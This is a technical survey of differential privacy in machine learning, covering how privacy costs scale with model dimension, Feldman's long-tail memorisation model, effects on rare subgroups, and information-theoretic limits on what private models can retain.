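At ε = 1, privacy adds a tenth as much excess loss as sampling does for a classifier with 10,000 parameters and a million training records, and the two add equal amounts if there are only 10,000 records. In general the terms are equal when d = ε²n, so at ε = 1 privacy becomes the main source of error once the model has more parameters than the dataset has records.

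Privacy can also make training slower. *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) proves that, for smooth convex losses, privately reaching an excess loss of α can take at least about √d/α gradient computations, where d is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and α = 0.01, this is about 3 million, while the part of the bound that does not depend on d is at most 10,000.

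### Do larger networks have to do worse?

Taken literally, these bounds imply that adding parameters to a network makes private training less accurate. Experimenters have often found the opposite, especially when they start from a model pretrained on public data.

The bounds do not strictly apply to neural networks, because a network's loss is not convex. They also describe the worst case, in which the data contain information in all d directions. In a real network, most gradients may lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension.

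One measure of this is the effective dimension, which *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) defines for linear regression as the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance in the direction where they vary most. For a million independent coordinates with equal variance, the effective dimension is a million, but if one has variance 1 and each of the others has variance one millionth, the effective dimension is about 2.

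Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that DP-SGD can benefit from this kind of structure without knowing which directions matter. Let G_r be the maximum length of the average loss's gradient outside the best r directions. If G_r shrinks faster than 1/√r, the excess loss for a convex problem no longer depends on d. For example, if G_r shrinks as 1/r, the privacy part of the excess loss is about (1/(εn))^(2/3), ignoring constants and δ. With a million records and ε = 1, this is 0.0001, regardless of the number of parameters.

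DP-SGD still adds noise in all d directions, but the loss hardly changes in most of them, so the noise there moves the parameters without doing much harm. This requires the parameters to be free to move. In the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues, the parameters must stay inside a ball, so noise in directions that hardly affect the loss leaves less room to move in the directions that reduce it.

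To see whether real gradients have this structure, Li and colleagues privately fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a language model pretrained on public text, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They trained about 7 million of its parameters at ε = 8 and reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They then repeated the private training but kept only the part of each average gradient that lay in 100 directions, while still adding noise in all 7 million. Accuracy was as good as before.

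This supports their explanation but does not confirm it. They measured gradients along one training run, while the theorem needs a bound at every setting of the parameters. The strength of the gradients' main directions fell roughly as r^(−0.6), only slightly faster than the theorem requires. They chose the 100 directions using gradients without noise, so the experiment does not give a private way to find them. The model had also already learned much about language, so it may have had only a few things left to learn.

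Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, found similar structure in image classifiers that they trained from scratch. Early in training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gradient of one layer had an effective rank of about 6 (a related measure of how many directions matter). Privacy noise at ε = 4 raised it to 483. With large batches, they recovered some of the lost accuracy by processing the noisy gradients differently, without weakening the privacy guarantee, so part of the loss in those runs came from the algorithm rather than the guarantee. With small batches, the same processing could reduce accuracy because the signal was too weak.

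### When low effective dimension is not enough

How much a low effective dimension helps depends on what the learner knows and on the error measure. Dagan, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions*, studied estimating a d-dimensional average when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. If the algorithm knows the covariance, meaning how much the data vary in each direction, it can add less noise where the data vary less, and the number of records it needs does not depend directly on d. When the covariance is unknown, the number their algorithm needs grows as d^(1/4), which is still slower than √d.

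*Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, November 2026) proves that some dependence on d is unavoidable when the covariance is unknown. In one of its constructions, the data vary only within a randomly chosen subspace that has more dimensions than there are records. The records reveal only some of the subspace's directions, and the others could point almost anywhere in the full space. A private algorithm must add noise in every direction a new record might reveal, so the noise has to cover the whole space. For a suitable subspace, not knowing the covariance multiplies the error by about √(d/n), which is 32 for a billion dimensions and a million records.

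This result limits the argument from effective dimension but does not refute it. The factor of 32 arises only when the effective dimension exceeds the number of records, whereas 100 directions were enough in the fine-tuning experiment. Gaucher and colleagues also constructed a hard case with a very low effective dimension, in which the coordinates vary independently by unknown amounts. The extra factor there is √d/n^1.5, which disappears above about a thousand records even for a billion dimensions.

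The error in these results is also the distance between the estimated average and the true one, so noise counts equally in every direction. But a network is useful if it predicts well, whatever its parameter values. Li and colleagues measure error by the loss, so noise in directions that barely change the loss does little harm in their theorem.

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, obtained a bound on prediction error that does not depend on the number of parameters at all. They analysed a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, so that training changes only the second. If the inputs have k coordinates, the excess error of private training is at most about

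k/(εn) + √(k/n) + √(n/k^1.5).

The bound holds for any sufficiently large network when n is much larger than k and much smaller than k^1.5. In this range, about k examples are enough to learn nearly everything that a non-private network of this kind could learn from n, and the remaining examples can offset the accuracy lost to privacy. If more data would still improve the non-private network, it is unclear whether the private one would improve as quickly. Convergence is also slow. For k = 1 million, n = 30 million and ε = 1, the three terms still add up to about 0.4, ignoring constants.

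Bombari and Mondelli also trained a fully connected two-layer network privately on 50,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. As they increased the number of parameters from about 10,000 to about 10 million, accuracy rose, then stayed level from roughly 100,000 parameters onwards, whereas the √d bound, taken literally, implies that it should fall.

Larger networks can be less accurate under private training, however. *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports private training at ε = 2 for a type of network that learns a separate function for each connection. On MNIST, accuracy peaked at a width of about 8 and then fell as the network grew. The effect of extra parameters therefore depends on the architecture and the training settings.

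### The argument that large models cannot be both accurate and private

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) uses lower bounds like these to argue that large models cannot combine high accuracy with strong privacy. It treats all of one user's data as the unit of privacy. The argument has three steps.

Training repeatedly averages vectors that come from users' data, so private training should be at least as hard as estimating an average privately. Suppose each of N users has a vector with d entries, one per model parameter, and length at most Δ. For any private method, there is some set of these vectors on which the expected squared error is at least about dΔ²/N², ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the privacy budget. If Δ grows as √d, as expected, the squared error is about d²/N². An accurate model would then need far more users than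 parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need more users than there are people on Earth.

The third step makes the problem look much harder than the lower bound implies. If the vectors grow as √d, an error that is small relative to their length should be acceptable. Dividing the error by Δ gives √d/N, whatever Δ is. For a trillion parameters, √d is a million, so 100 million users could reduce the error to about 1% of the maximum vector length. DP-SGD also limits Δ by clipping, although clipping can distort the average.

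The problem is still hard after this correction because, when users' data differ greatly, their gradients point in different directions and largely cancel. The average can then be much shorter than the individual vectors, so an error of 1% of the maximum length could be larger than the average itself.

The other two steps also fall short of proving impossibility for real models. Some learning problems consist entirely of estimating averages, so a method that could privately solve every learning problem must be able to estimate averages. This does not show that learning to predict text is equally hard. The lower bound in the second step guarantees only that some set of vectors is hard to average privately, and real gradients may be much easier.

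El-Mhamdi and colleagues convincingly answer the common objection that private fine-tuning gives good results. The guarantee in those cases covers only the fine-tuning data, so the results do not show that a large model can be private as a whole. VaultGemma is a better counterexample because its guarantee covers all of its training. But that guarantee is per sequence, not per user, and a model can learn a useful amount under it and still lose a lot of accuracy.

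Their argument is strongest when it rests on differences between users, not on the number of parameters. They accept that if all users' data were alike, a model could be both accurate and private, because removing one user would hardly change what it learned. Real users write about different people, places and events, and some of what a model could learn appears in only one user's data.

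## The long-tail model: why accurate prediction can require memorising

A private learner can hardly use information that appears in only one record. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduces a statistical model for calculating how much accuracy the learner loses as a result.

Image classifiers trained without differential privacy often label 95–100% of their training images correctly but only 50–80% of new ones. Large datasets contain oddities and wrong labels, so a network that fits nearly all its training data must have memorised many of these. Feldman proved that, for some realistic kinds of data, a learner must memorise in this way to reach the lowest possible error, contrary to the traditional view that a good learner should avoid it. On such data, anything that limits memorisation, including differential privacy, reduces accuracy.

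### Useful rare cases and useless outliers

Feldman assumes that data consist of many subpopulations, each containing similar inputs with the same label. In a collection of bird photographs, one subpopulation might be the photographs of a single species in flight, seen from below. Subpopulations need not match categories people would name, because they depend on which inputs the learner treats as similar.

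Subpopulation frequencies are long-tailed, so many rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data. Datasets with detailed annotations show this pattern. In SUN, a collection of labelled photographs, a few kinds of object appear very often and most appear rarely. Within a single kind, such as buses, some views are common and many are rare. The learner is not given the frequency of any particular subpopulation in advance. It cannot infer a rare subpopulation's label from the rest of the data, so it needs at least one example from that subpopulation.

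One example is not enough to show whether a subpopulation is worth learning. Suppose a learner has 10,000 training photographs. Half of all photographs come from 5,000 unusual subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. On average, about 1,840 of the unusual subpopulations will appear exactly once in the training set, along with nearly 5,000 of the outliers.

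Each of these examples is a singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation. Memorising the label of an unusual singleton gives the right answer for one new photograph in 10,000, whereas memorising an outlier is almost useless. Memorising all the unusual singletons would raise accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the outliers, so it must memorise both to get the full gain.

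### Defining label memorisation

Let A be a learning algorithm, S a dataset, and (x_i, y_i) the i-th example in it, with input x_i and label y_i. Feldman defines the memorisation of that label as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr_{h∼A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] − Pr_{h∼A(S∖i)}[h(x_i) = y_i].

Here h is the trained model, which varies because training is random, and S∖i is the dataset without example i. If networks trained with an unusual photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.85.

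The average of this quantity over all examples is essentially the difference between training accuracy and test accuracy. A classifier that gets 100% of its training images and 75% of new images right has an average memorisation of 0.25. A private learner with a small ε must therefore have a small difference between its training and test accuracy.

### The cost of not fitting a singleton

In the simplest version of the model, each of N subpopulations is a single point. Nature chooses each point's frequency at random from a list, rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1, and chooses the labels separately. The learner sees n labelled examples. Feldman proved that

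excess error ≥ τ₁ · E[number of singletons that the trained model mislabels],

where E denotes an average over the random choices and

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

with α standing for the frequency of a random subpopulation.

The number τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once among n examples. A subpopulation of frequency α does so with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, τ₁ is the average of the possible frequencies, each weighted by this probability.

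Feldman's proof starts from the fact that the labels are chosen independently of the frequencies and so carry no information about them. A model's expected error is therefore the sum, over subpopulations, of the probability of mislabelling each one multiplied by its expected frequency. The best learner makes no mistake on a subpopulation that appears in the data, because the data include its true label, and chooses the most probable label for one that doesn't. Each singleton that a model mislabels adds τ₁ to this lowest possible error, and each mislabelled subpopulation with ℓ training examples adds τ_ℓ, its expected frequency given ℓ appearances. The best learner memorises every training label, which does not require knowing the frequencies.

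Feldman calculates the loss in accuracy for the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that got every singleton wrong would lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.47). With ten equally common labels, random guessing would get a tenth of the singletons right, reducing the loss to about 7 points.

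Even the best learner in this example has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new cases come from subpopulations that never appeared in training, and it guesses wrong on nine tenths of them. Not memorising singletons raises the error to about 22%.

A large number of rare cases makes memorisation valuable only if some subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, so that they are likely to appear about once in training and about once in the next n cases. Feldman shows that if every subpopulation is either common enough to appear many times or has a frequency below 1/(2n²), ignoring all those that appear only once in training adds at most 1/n to the error.

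The theorem also explains why accurate learners memorise wrong labels. Suppose annotators gave random labels to a random fifth of the examples. A singleton's label is still the best available guess, so ignoring it adds at least 80% as much error as it would without the noise. When a subpopulation has many examples, however, the learner can infer the correct label from the majority, and memorising a wrong one reduces accuracy.

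### What a private learner loses

Suppose the rest of the data leave all |Y| possible labels of a singleton equally likely. A model trained without the singleton's label predicts it correctly with probability 1/|Y|, so a private learner that has trained on the label does so with probability at most

e^ε/|Y| + δ.

This bound does not depend on the training algorithm. It holds even if the privacy guarantee protects only the labels, and even if the learner publishes a single prediction instead of a whole model. The conflict between accuracy and privacy is unusually direct here, because accurate prediction on the rare subpopulation depends on one person's label.

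Each singleton adds at least τ₁(1 − e^ε/|Y| − δ) to the expected error. For a subpopulation with ℓ examples, group privacy bounds the probability of a correct prediction by e^(ℓε)/|Y|, apart from a term in δ. The table applies both bounds to the Zipf example with ten classes, ignoring δ, and gives losses in percentage points.

| ε | Highest chance of predicting a singleton's label | Minimum loss on singletons | Minimum loss on all subpopulations |
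|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7.1 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

At ε = 0.1, most of the loss comes from subpopulations that appear several times. Adding this loss to the unavoidable 15% error gives a total error of about 40%. At ε = 2, only subpopulations that appear once contribute to the bound.

Feldman concluded that better techniques would probably close part of the accuracy gap between private and ordinary networks, but that some of it is inherent in long-tailed data.

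### How much more data privacy requires

An ordinary learner in this model needs one example from a subpopulation to label it correctly. For a private learner, e^(ℓε)/|Y| has to be close to 1, so it needs roughly

ℓ = ln|Y|/ε

examples. With ten classes, that is about 23 at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 1, ignoring δ.

A simple voting learner comes close to this limit. For each subpopulation, it counts the training examples with each label and picks a label with probability proportional to e^(ε · count), which is a version of the exponential mechanism. Adding or removing one example changes one count by 1, so the full set of predictions is private with budget ε. If all ℓ examples in a subpopulation have the same label, the learner picks that label with probability e^(ℓε)/(e^(ℓε) + |Y| − 1). At ε = 0.1 with ten classes, this probability is 53% with 23 examples and 90% with 44.

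Privacy therefore raises the data requirement by a similar factor for every rare subpopulation. In the Zipf example, an ordinary learner reaches 15% error with 50,000 examples. To match that error at ε = 0.1, any private learner needs at least 23 times as many examples (about 1.1 million), and the voting learner needs about 34 times as many.

Worst-case theory gives the same trade-off between privacy and the number of examples needed per subpopulation. If each of N subpopulations can have any of |Y| labels, there are |Y|^N possible rules, so the exponential mechanism needs on the order of N · ln|Y|/ε examples, or ln|Y|/ε per subpopulation.

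The extra examples must come from different records. If the privacy unit is a user, the learner needs photographs from 23 different people. A very rare disease may not have that many patients.

### Why some groups lose more

Feldman also calculated how the loss of accuracy varies between groups of people, assuming ten classes, Zipf frequencies and a learner whose memorisation of any label is at most 1/2. Such a learner labels a singleton correctly at most 60% of the time, because memorisation adds at most 50 percentage points to the 10% chance of guessing correctly. A private learner with ε = ln 6, about 1.8, has the same limit.

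| Subpopulations, N | Examples, n | Lowest possible error | Error added by limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a dataset contains 50,000 examples from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority, and each group has 5,000 subpopulations. Limiting memorisation lowers accuracy on the minority by more than twice as many percentage points as on the majority. A group can also lose more accuracy because it is more varied. If two groups each supply 50,000 examples, but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other 5,000, the more varied group loses twice as much.

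The majority's error rises more in relative terms, by about 80% (from 1.8% to 3.3%), compared with about 30% for the minority (from 11.3% to 14.8%). But the minority still gets more additional mistakes per person, which is usually what matters to the people affected. Feldman suggests giving groups different privacy budgets to even out the harm, if the gain in accuracy justifies the greater privacy risk.

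Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, studied private learners with ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on subpopulations with more than one training example. They proved that, for suitable long-tailed data, such a learner can have an overall error below 2.5% while its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The rare subpopulations in their construction make up a small share of the data, so errors on them barely raise the overall error. A strict enough privacy budget narrows the difference, but only because the learner starts to fail on common cases too.

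### What happens at larger budgets

The bound e^ε/|Y| reaches 1 at ε = ln|Y|, which is 2.3 for ten classes, and any larger ε makes it uninformative. Many privacy budgets in deep learning are larger. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) examines the US Census Bureau's budget for the 2020 census, which was 19.61.

The threshold depends on how hard the label is to guess. It rises to 6.9 with 1,000 equally likely classes, and falls to 0.7 if the rest of the data allow a guess that is right half the time.

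Some private learners do memorise at large ε, so a better proof could not make the bound useful there. At ε = 8 with ten classes, the voting learner predicts a singleton's label correctly 99.7% of the time, and in the Zipf example privacy reduces its accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points.

DP-SGD cannot do the same at ε = 8, because its Gaussian noise gives stronger protection than the stated ε and δ indicate. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derived a bound that uses an algorithm's whole privacy guarantee instead of one pair of ε and δ. If a guess made without someone's record succeeds with probability p, then under a Gaussian guarantee the record can raise that probability to at most

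Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The parameter μ measures the privacy loss. Working out whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a Gaussian guarantee matched the exact privacy curves of large DP-SGD training runs almost perfectly. For one image classifier, a single pair of ε and δ would have allowed a 10% chance to rise to 99.95%, while the full analysis limited it to 61%.

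The next table compares the two bounds for a singleton with ten equally likely labels and δ = 10⁻⁵. The values of μ come from a conversion formula in Kulynych and Honkela's *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026).

| ε | μ | Highest chance of the right label, from ε alone | Highest chance under the Gaussian guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 74% | 22% |
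| 8 | 1.67 | 100% | 65% |

In the Zipf example, Gaussian noise at ε = 8 therefore still reduces accuracy by at least 2.8 percentage points on singletons alone. More examples help because μ grows in proportion to the number of examples in the subpopulation. At ε = 2, 95% accuracy on a subpopulation requires at least six examples under the Gaussian guarantee, but only two under the bound from ε alone.

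The voting learner avoids nearly all of this loss at the same ε, but only by revealing almost every singleton's label to anyone who asks for a prediction. DP-SGD at ε = 8 is less accurate on singletons because it protects them better. Whether the loss is avoidable depends on whether the developer wants to satisfy a stated ε or limit the actual chance of exposure.

If the aim is to limit exposure, a more precise analysis of the risk can still recover accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of text, adding enough noise that no attack could raise the chance of reconstructing a record by more than 15 percentage points. An earlier method of calculating this risk required so much noise that accuracy was 52%. With their own bound, they met the same limit with less noise, and accuracy rose to 70%.

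### Do real networks fit the model?

Feldman's simplest model treats a subpopulation as a single point that can recur, but a real photograph almost never recurs exactly. Fitting a training image therefore affects accuracy on new images only if it changes the predictions on similar ones. One could change a network's predictions on its exact training images without changing its error on new images.

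Feldman therefore adds an assumption called coupling. It requires that the model's prediction on a singleton and its prediction on a random member of the same subpopulation have distributions that differ by at most 1 − λ₁, for some λ₁ between 0 and 1. Misclassifying a singleton then raises the expected error by λ₁τ₁. If λ₁ is 0.5, the 7-point loss in the Zipf example becomes 3.5 points.

Coupling is perfect for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided that members of a subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything else. Feldman also proved that λ₁ is close to 1 for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, if the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples and the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. Coupling is plausible for deep networks because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds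 of classifier, but it is unproven. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) later looked for the effects of coupling in image classifiers and found many test images whose classification depended on one similar, memorised training image.

The assumption that the rest of the data do not reveal a rare label is harder to defend. A network with good general features may recognise an unfamiliar species as a bird. If it would classify 70% of a subpopulation correctly without training on any examples from it, a private learner can lose accuracy on at most the other 30%. Feldman allows that a simple rule for the label may exist but that the learner may lack the computing power to find it. The loss then depends on the learner as well as the data, and a better architecture or features learned from public data could reduce it under the same privacy guarantee.

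Rarity alone is also a poor guide to how hard a subpopulation's labels are to guess, and so to how much accuracy it loses under private training. Sanyal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the gender label in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They divided the images into subpopulations in two ways, each using a different set of 11 attributes, such as hair colour. The two divisions had similar distributions of subpopulation sizes, but private training greatly reduced accuracy on the small subpopulations in only one of them.

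On the other hand, the formula may underestimate the value of memorisation, because it counts only the benefit to the singleton's own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features. If so, a private learner would lose accuracy on those combinations too.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) connects the long-tail model more closely to DP-SGD. It analyses a two-layer network that learns both a clear signal for each class and less regular patterns in individual examples, and proves that, under DP-SGD, the network's error is significantly higher on long-tailed cases than on the data as a whole. The result requires strong conditions on the data and the network's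 size, but it does not treat subpopulations as isolated points.

Feldman's theorem concerns only labels, which are usually a small part of a record. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs related problems in which an accurate learner must retain nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

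## Information-theoretic results: when whole examples must be retained

With ten classes, a label carries about 3.3 bits of information, while a photograph can hold millions. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues calculated how much information about whole training examples an accurate model must retain.

The mutual information I(X; M | P) measures retention, where X is the training data, M the trained model and P the distribution that the data come from. It is the number of bits by which seeing M reduces uncertainty about X for an observer who already knows P exactly. Since this observer knows every general pattern, the measure counts only what is particular to this dataset, such as errors and irrelevant details. Below, d is the number of bits in one example, so n examples contain at most nd bits.

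### Two tasks that force a model to retain its data

Next-symbol prediction is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a secret reference string of d random bits. An example consists of the subpopulation's name and a prefix of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. Random errors flip some of the bits. The learner must predict the next bit for new prefixes.

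Suppose one reference string is 10110100, and the learner's only example from it is 100101, which has an error in the third bit. The learner might later be given the first two bits and have to predict the third, or be given the first four and have to predict the fifth. Each prediction uses only one bit of the example, but the learner cannot determine in advance which one, so it has to keep all six. It also cannot detect that the third bit is wrong, so it keeps the error. An observer who knows the true string can then find the error in the model's predictions, which reveals something about this example.

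Cluster labelling is a simplified version of image classification. Members of a cluster have the same bits at a small, secret set of positions, and their other bits are random. The learner must identify which cluster a new example belongs to. With a thousand clusters and a million positions, roughly 3,200 positions in each cluster are fixed. Two members of a cluster then agree on about 501,600 positions, while unrelated examples agree on about 500,000, give or take 500. A learner with one example from a cluster does not know which positions are fixed, so it has to compare nearly all of them. If it kept only a quarter of them, a new example would match about 20 of the several hundred other examples that are alone in their clusters as well as it matches the right one.

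For both tasks, Brown and colleagues considered n examples from n equally common subpopulations, so that about 37% of the examples are singletons. They proved that every learner with near-optimal accuracy has

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd),

which means at least a constant fraction of nd. This holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. In next-symbol prediction, as the learner's error approaches the lowest possible, the model must contain nearly all the information about its singletons that P does not already provide. In cluster labelling, the proof guarantees at most 72% of the singletons' bits, though they conjecture that the true figure is close to 100%.

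The theorem gives no practical way to extract the data. In an experiment on synthetic cluster data, however, simple attacks that used only model predictions recovered on average over 97% of the singletons' bits from logistic regression and a small neural network.

### How accurate the learner has to be

The amount a model must retain falls quickly if a somewhat higher error is acceptable. The table applies a bound by Brown and colleagues to next-symbol prediction with a single error-free training string. The lowest possible error is about 25%, because about half of all questions concern bits beyond the end of the training string, which the learner can only guess.

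| Error on new questions | Minimum share of the string's information retained |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 26% | 86% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 35% | 28% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0% |

The full task is more demanding because the observer already knows the reference strings, so only the random errors count. If errors flip 10% of the bits, the lower bound is above zero only for learners within about 1.2 percentage points of the best possible error. The result for cluster labelling is more robust because it covers learners within 10 percentage points.

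### Why a private model cannot retain this much

Suppose an algorithm A is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. Changing n records turns any dataset x into any other dataset x′, so by group privacy

Pr[A(x) = m] ≤ e^(εn) · Pr[A(x′) = m]

for every possible model m. Averaging the right-hand side over random datasets x′ replaces the last probability with Pr[M = m], the overall probability of that model. Mutual information is the average of ln(Pr[M = m | X = x] / Pr[M = m]), and this logarithm is never more than εn. Therefore

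I(X; M | P) ≤ εn nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A private model can retain at most ε nats per record on average, however long the records are.

For example, suppose a model is trained for next-symbol prediction on 1,000 examples, with strings of 10,000 bits and errors in 10% of the bits. To reach the best possible accuracy, the model must retain about 850 bits per training example, which requires a privacy budget of at least 590. Accepting half a percentage point more error lowers the minimum budget to about 270, which still gives no meaningful protection.

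Like the group-privacy argument for thresholds, this derivation fails when δ is positive. Brown and colleagues instead bound the information about one record at a time, with the others held fixed. If the records are independent, the total is at most

n · (2ε · (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1) + δd + h(δ)),

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ and is tiny when δ is. The term δd allows for an algorithm that reveals a whole record with probability δ. At ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ and d = 10,000, the bound is about 23 bits per record, still far below 850. Approximate privacy therefore does not resolve the conflict. For small ε the first term is about 2ε², so at ε = 0.1 a model can retain only about 0.02 nats per record.

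Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when rare leaks are large. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, use a stricter measure called approximate max-information. It is based on the ratio between the probability of any event for a model and its own training data and the probability of that event for the same model and an unrelated dataset. Ignoring constants, for independent records and ε up to 1/2, the logarithm of this ratio is at most ε²n + n√(δ/ε), after allowing for a failure probability of e^(−ε²n) + n√(δ/ε). This bound is informative only if δ is well below ε/n², a much stricter condition than the usual δ < 1/n.

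### How more examples reduce the requirement

The theorem of Brown and colleagues depends on singletons, which are examples that are the only ones drawn from their subpopulation. With k equally common subpopulations, a dataset of k examples contains many singletons, but a dataset of somewhat more than k log k examples contains almost none, and the theorem then gives no useful bound.

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how the memorisation requirement falls as a learner gets more examples from the same cluster. In their basic task, the learner receives n examples from one cluster and must distinguish new members from background points.

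The proof by Feldman and colleagues uses the fact that the model can get information about a new member of the cluster only through the training data. Members resemble one another only weakly, so at most a small fraction ρ of the model's information about its training data is also information about a new member. This bound is a strong data processing inequality. Accurate classification requires a certain amount of information about the new member, so the model must contain at least 1/ρ times that amount about its training data. The proof then subtracts from this total whatever the model has learned about the cluster in general.

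In their main example, background points come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the cluster's members scatter around a random centre. The correlation λ between a member and the centre is a constant divided by d^(1/4), just large enough for an ordinary learner to succeed with one example. Any learner with an error of at most α, for α below 1/2, must retain at least

((1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n)) · (1 − 2α) · log((1 − α)/α) = Ω(d/n)

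bits of information specific to its training data. The results for all three types of cluster are as follows.

| Type of cluster | Information the model must retain | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d/n | lower bound for any n, matched up to about √d |
| Boolean: each bit matches the centre slightly more often than not | d/n | up to about √d |
| Boolean | almost none | above about √d · log d |
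| Sparse: the clusters of Brown and colleagues | d/4ⁿ | up to a small multiple of log d |

These rates omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the Boolean lower bound assumes a very loose limit on the number of possible models. With four examples instead of one, the requirement falls to 1/4 for Gaussian clusters and to 1/64 for sparse ones.

For Gaussian clusters, averaging the examples removes some of the noise, so a classifier can work with only about d/n coordinates of the average. In a sparse cluster, the training examples agree at all the fixed positions and, by chance, at some others. Each further example removes about half of the chance agreements, which roughly doubles the share of fixed positions among the remaining agreements. The number of positions the classifier needs is inversely proportional to the square of this share, so each further example cuts it by about a factor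 of four. With a million positions, 21 examples leave only about one chance agreement, so the learner can identify the fixed positions almost exactly.

Together with the limit on private models, these bounds show how many examples privacy requires. For small ε and negligible δ, a private model can retain on the order of ε²n nats about n independent records. A Gaussian cluster requires on the order of d/n, so a private learner needs at least on the order of

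√d/ε

examples from the cluster, compared with one for an ordinary learner. This is the same growth with d as for estimating d averages privately. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. In Feldman's label model, where the learner can already recognise the subpopulation and lacks only its label, the corresponding number was about 23 for ten classes. The loss on rare cases may therefore be much larger when the learner must also work out from private data what the members of a group have in common.

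This number depends heavily on the shape and separation of the clusters. Doubling λ divides the information requirement by about 16 and the number of examples a private learner needs by about 4. For sparse clusters, the same argument gives a requirement of only order log d examples.

Feldman and colleagues also proved that the requirements of separate clusters add up. With k clusters and n = k log k examples, most clusters have about log k examples each, so for Gaussian clusters the model must retain on the order of kd/log k bits in total. They describe this as proportional to nd up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With a million clusters, the amount retained is only about 0.5% of the training data, ignoring constants.

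### Counting examples instead of bits

A model can retain d bits by storing one example completely or by storing a little about each of many. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) use conditional mutual information to count how many examples the model stores information about. They draw n pairs of examples and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example enters the training set. They then measure how much the trained model reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all 2n examples. Each pair contributes at most one bit, however long the examples are.

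Attias and colleagues studied the same convex, Lipschitz losses as in the bounds on private optimisation, with the maximum gradient length and the size of the parameter region both on the order of 1. For every learner whose excess loss is at most α, there is a distribution on which the model reveals Ω(1/α²) bits. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the bound is Ω(1/α). An ordinary learner needs about 1/α² examples in the first case and 1/α in the second, so one that uses no more data than necessary reveals the membership of a constant fraction of its training set. They also constructed an efficient attack that identifies on the order of 1/α² training examples (1/α in the strongly convex case), with an arbitrarily small probability of mistaking any fresh example for a training example.

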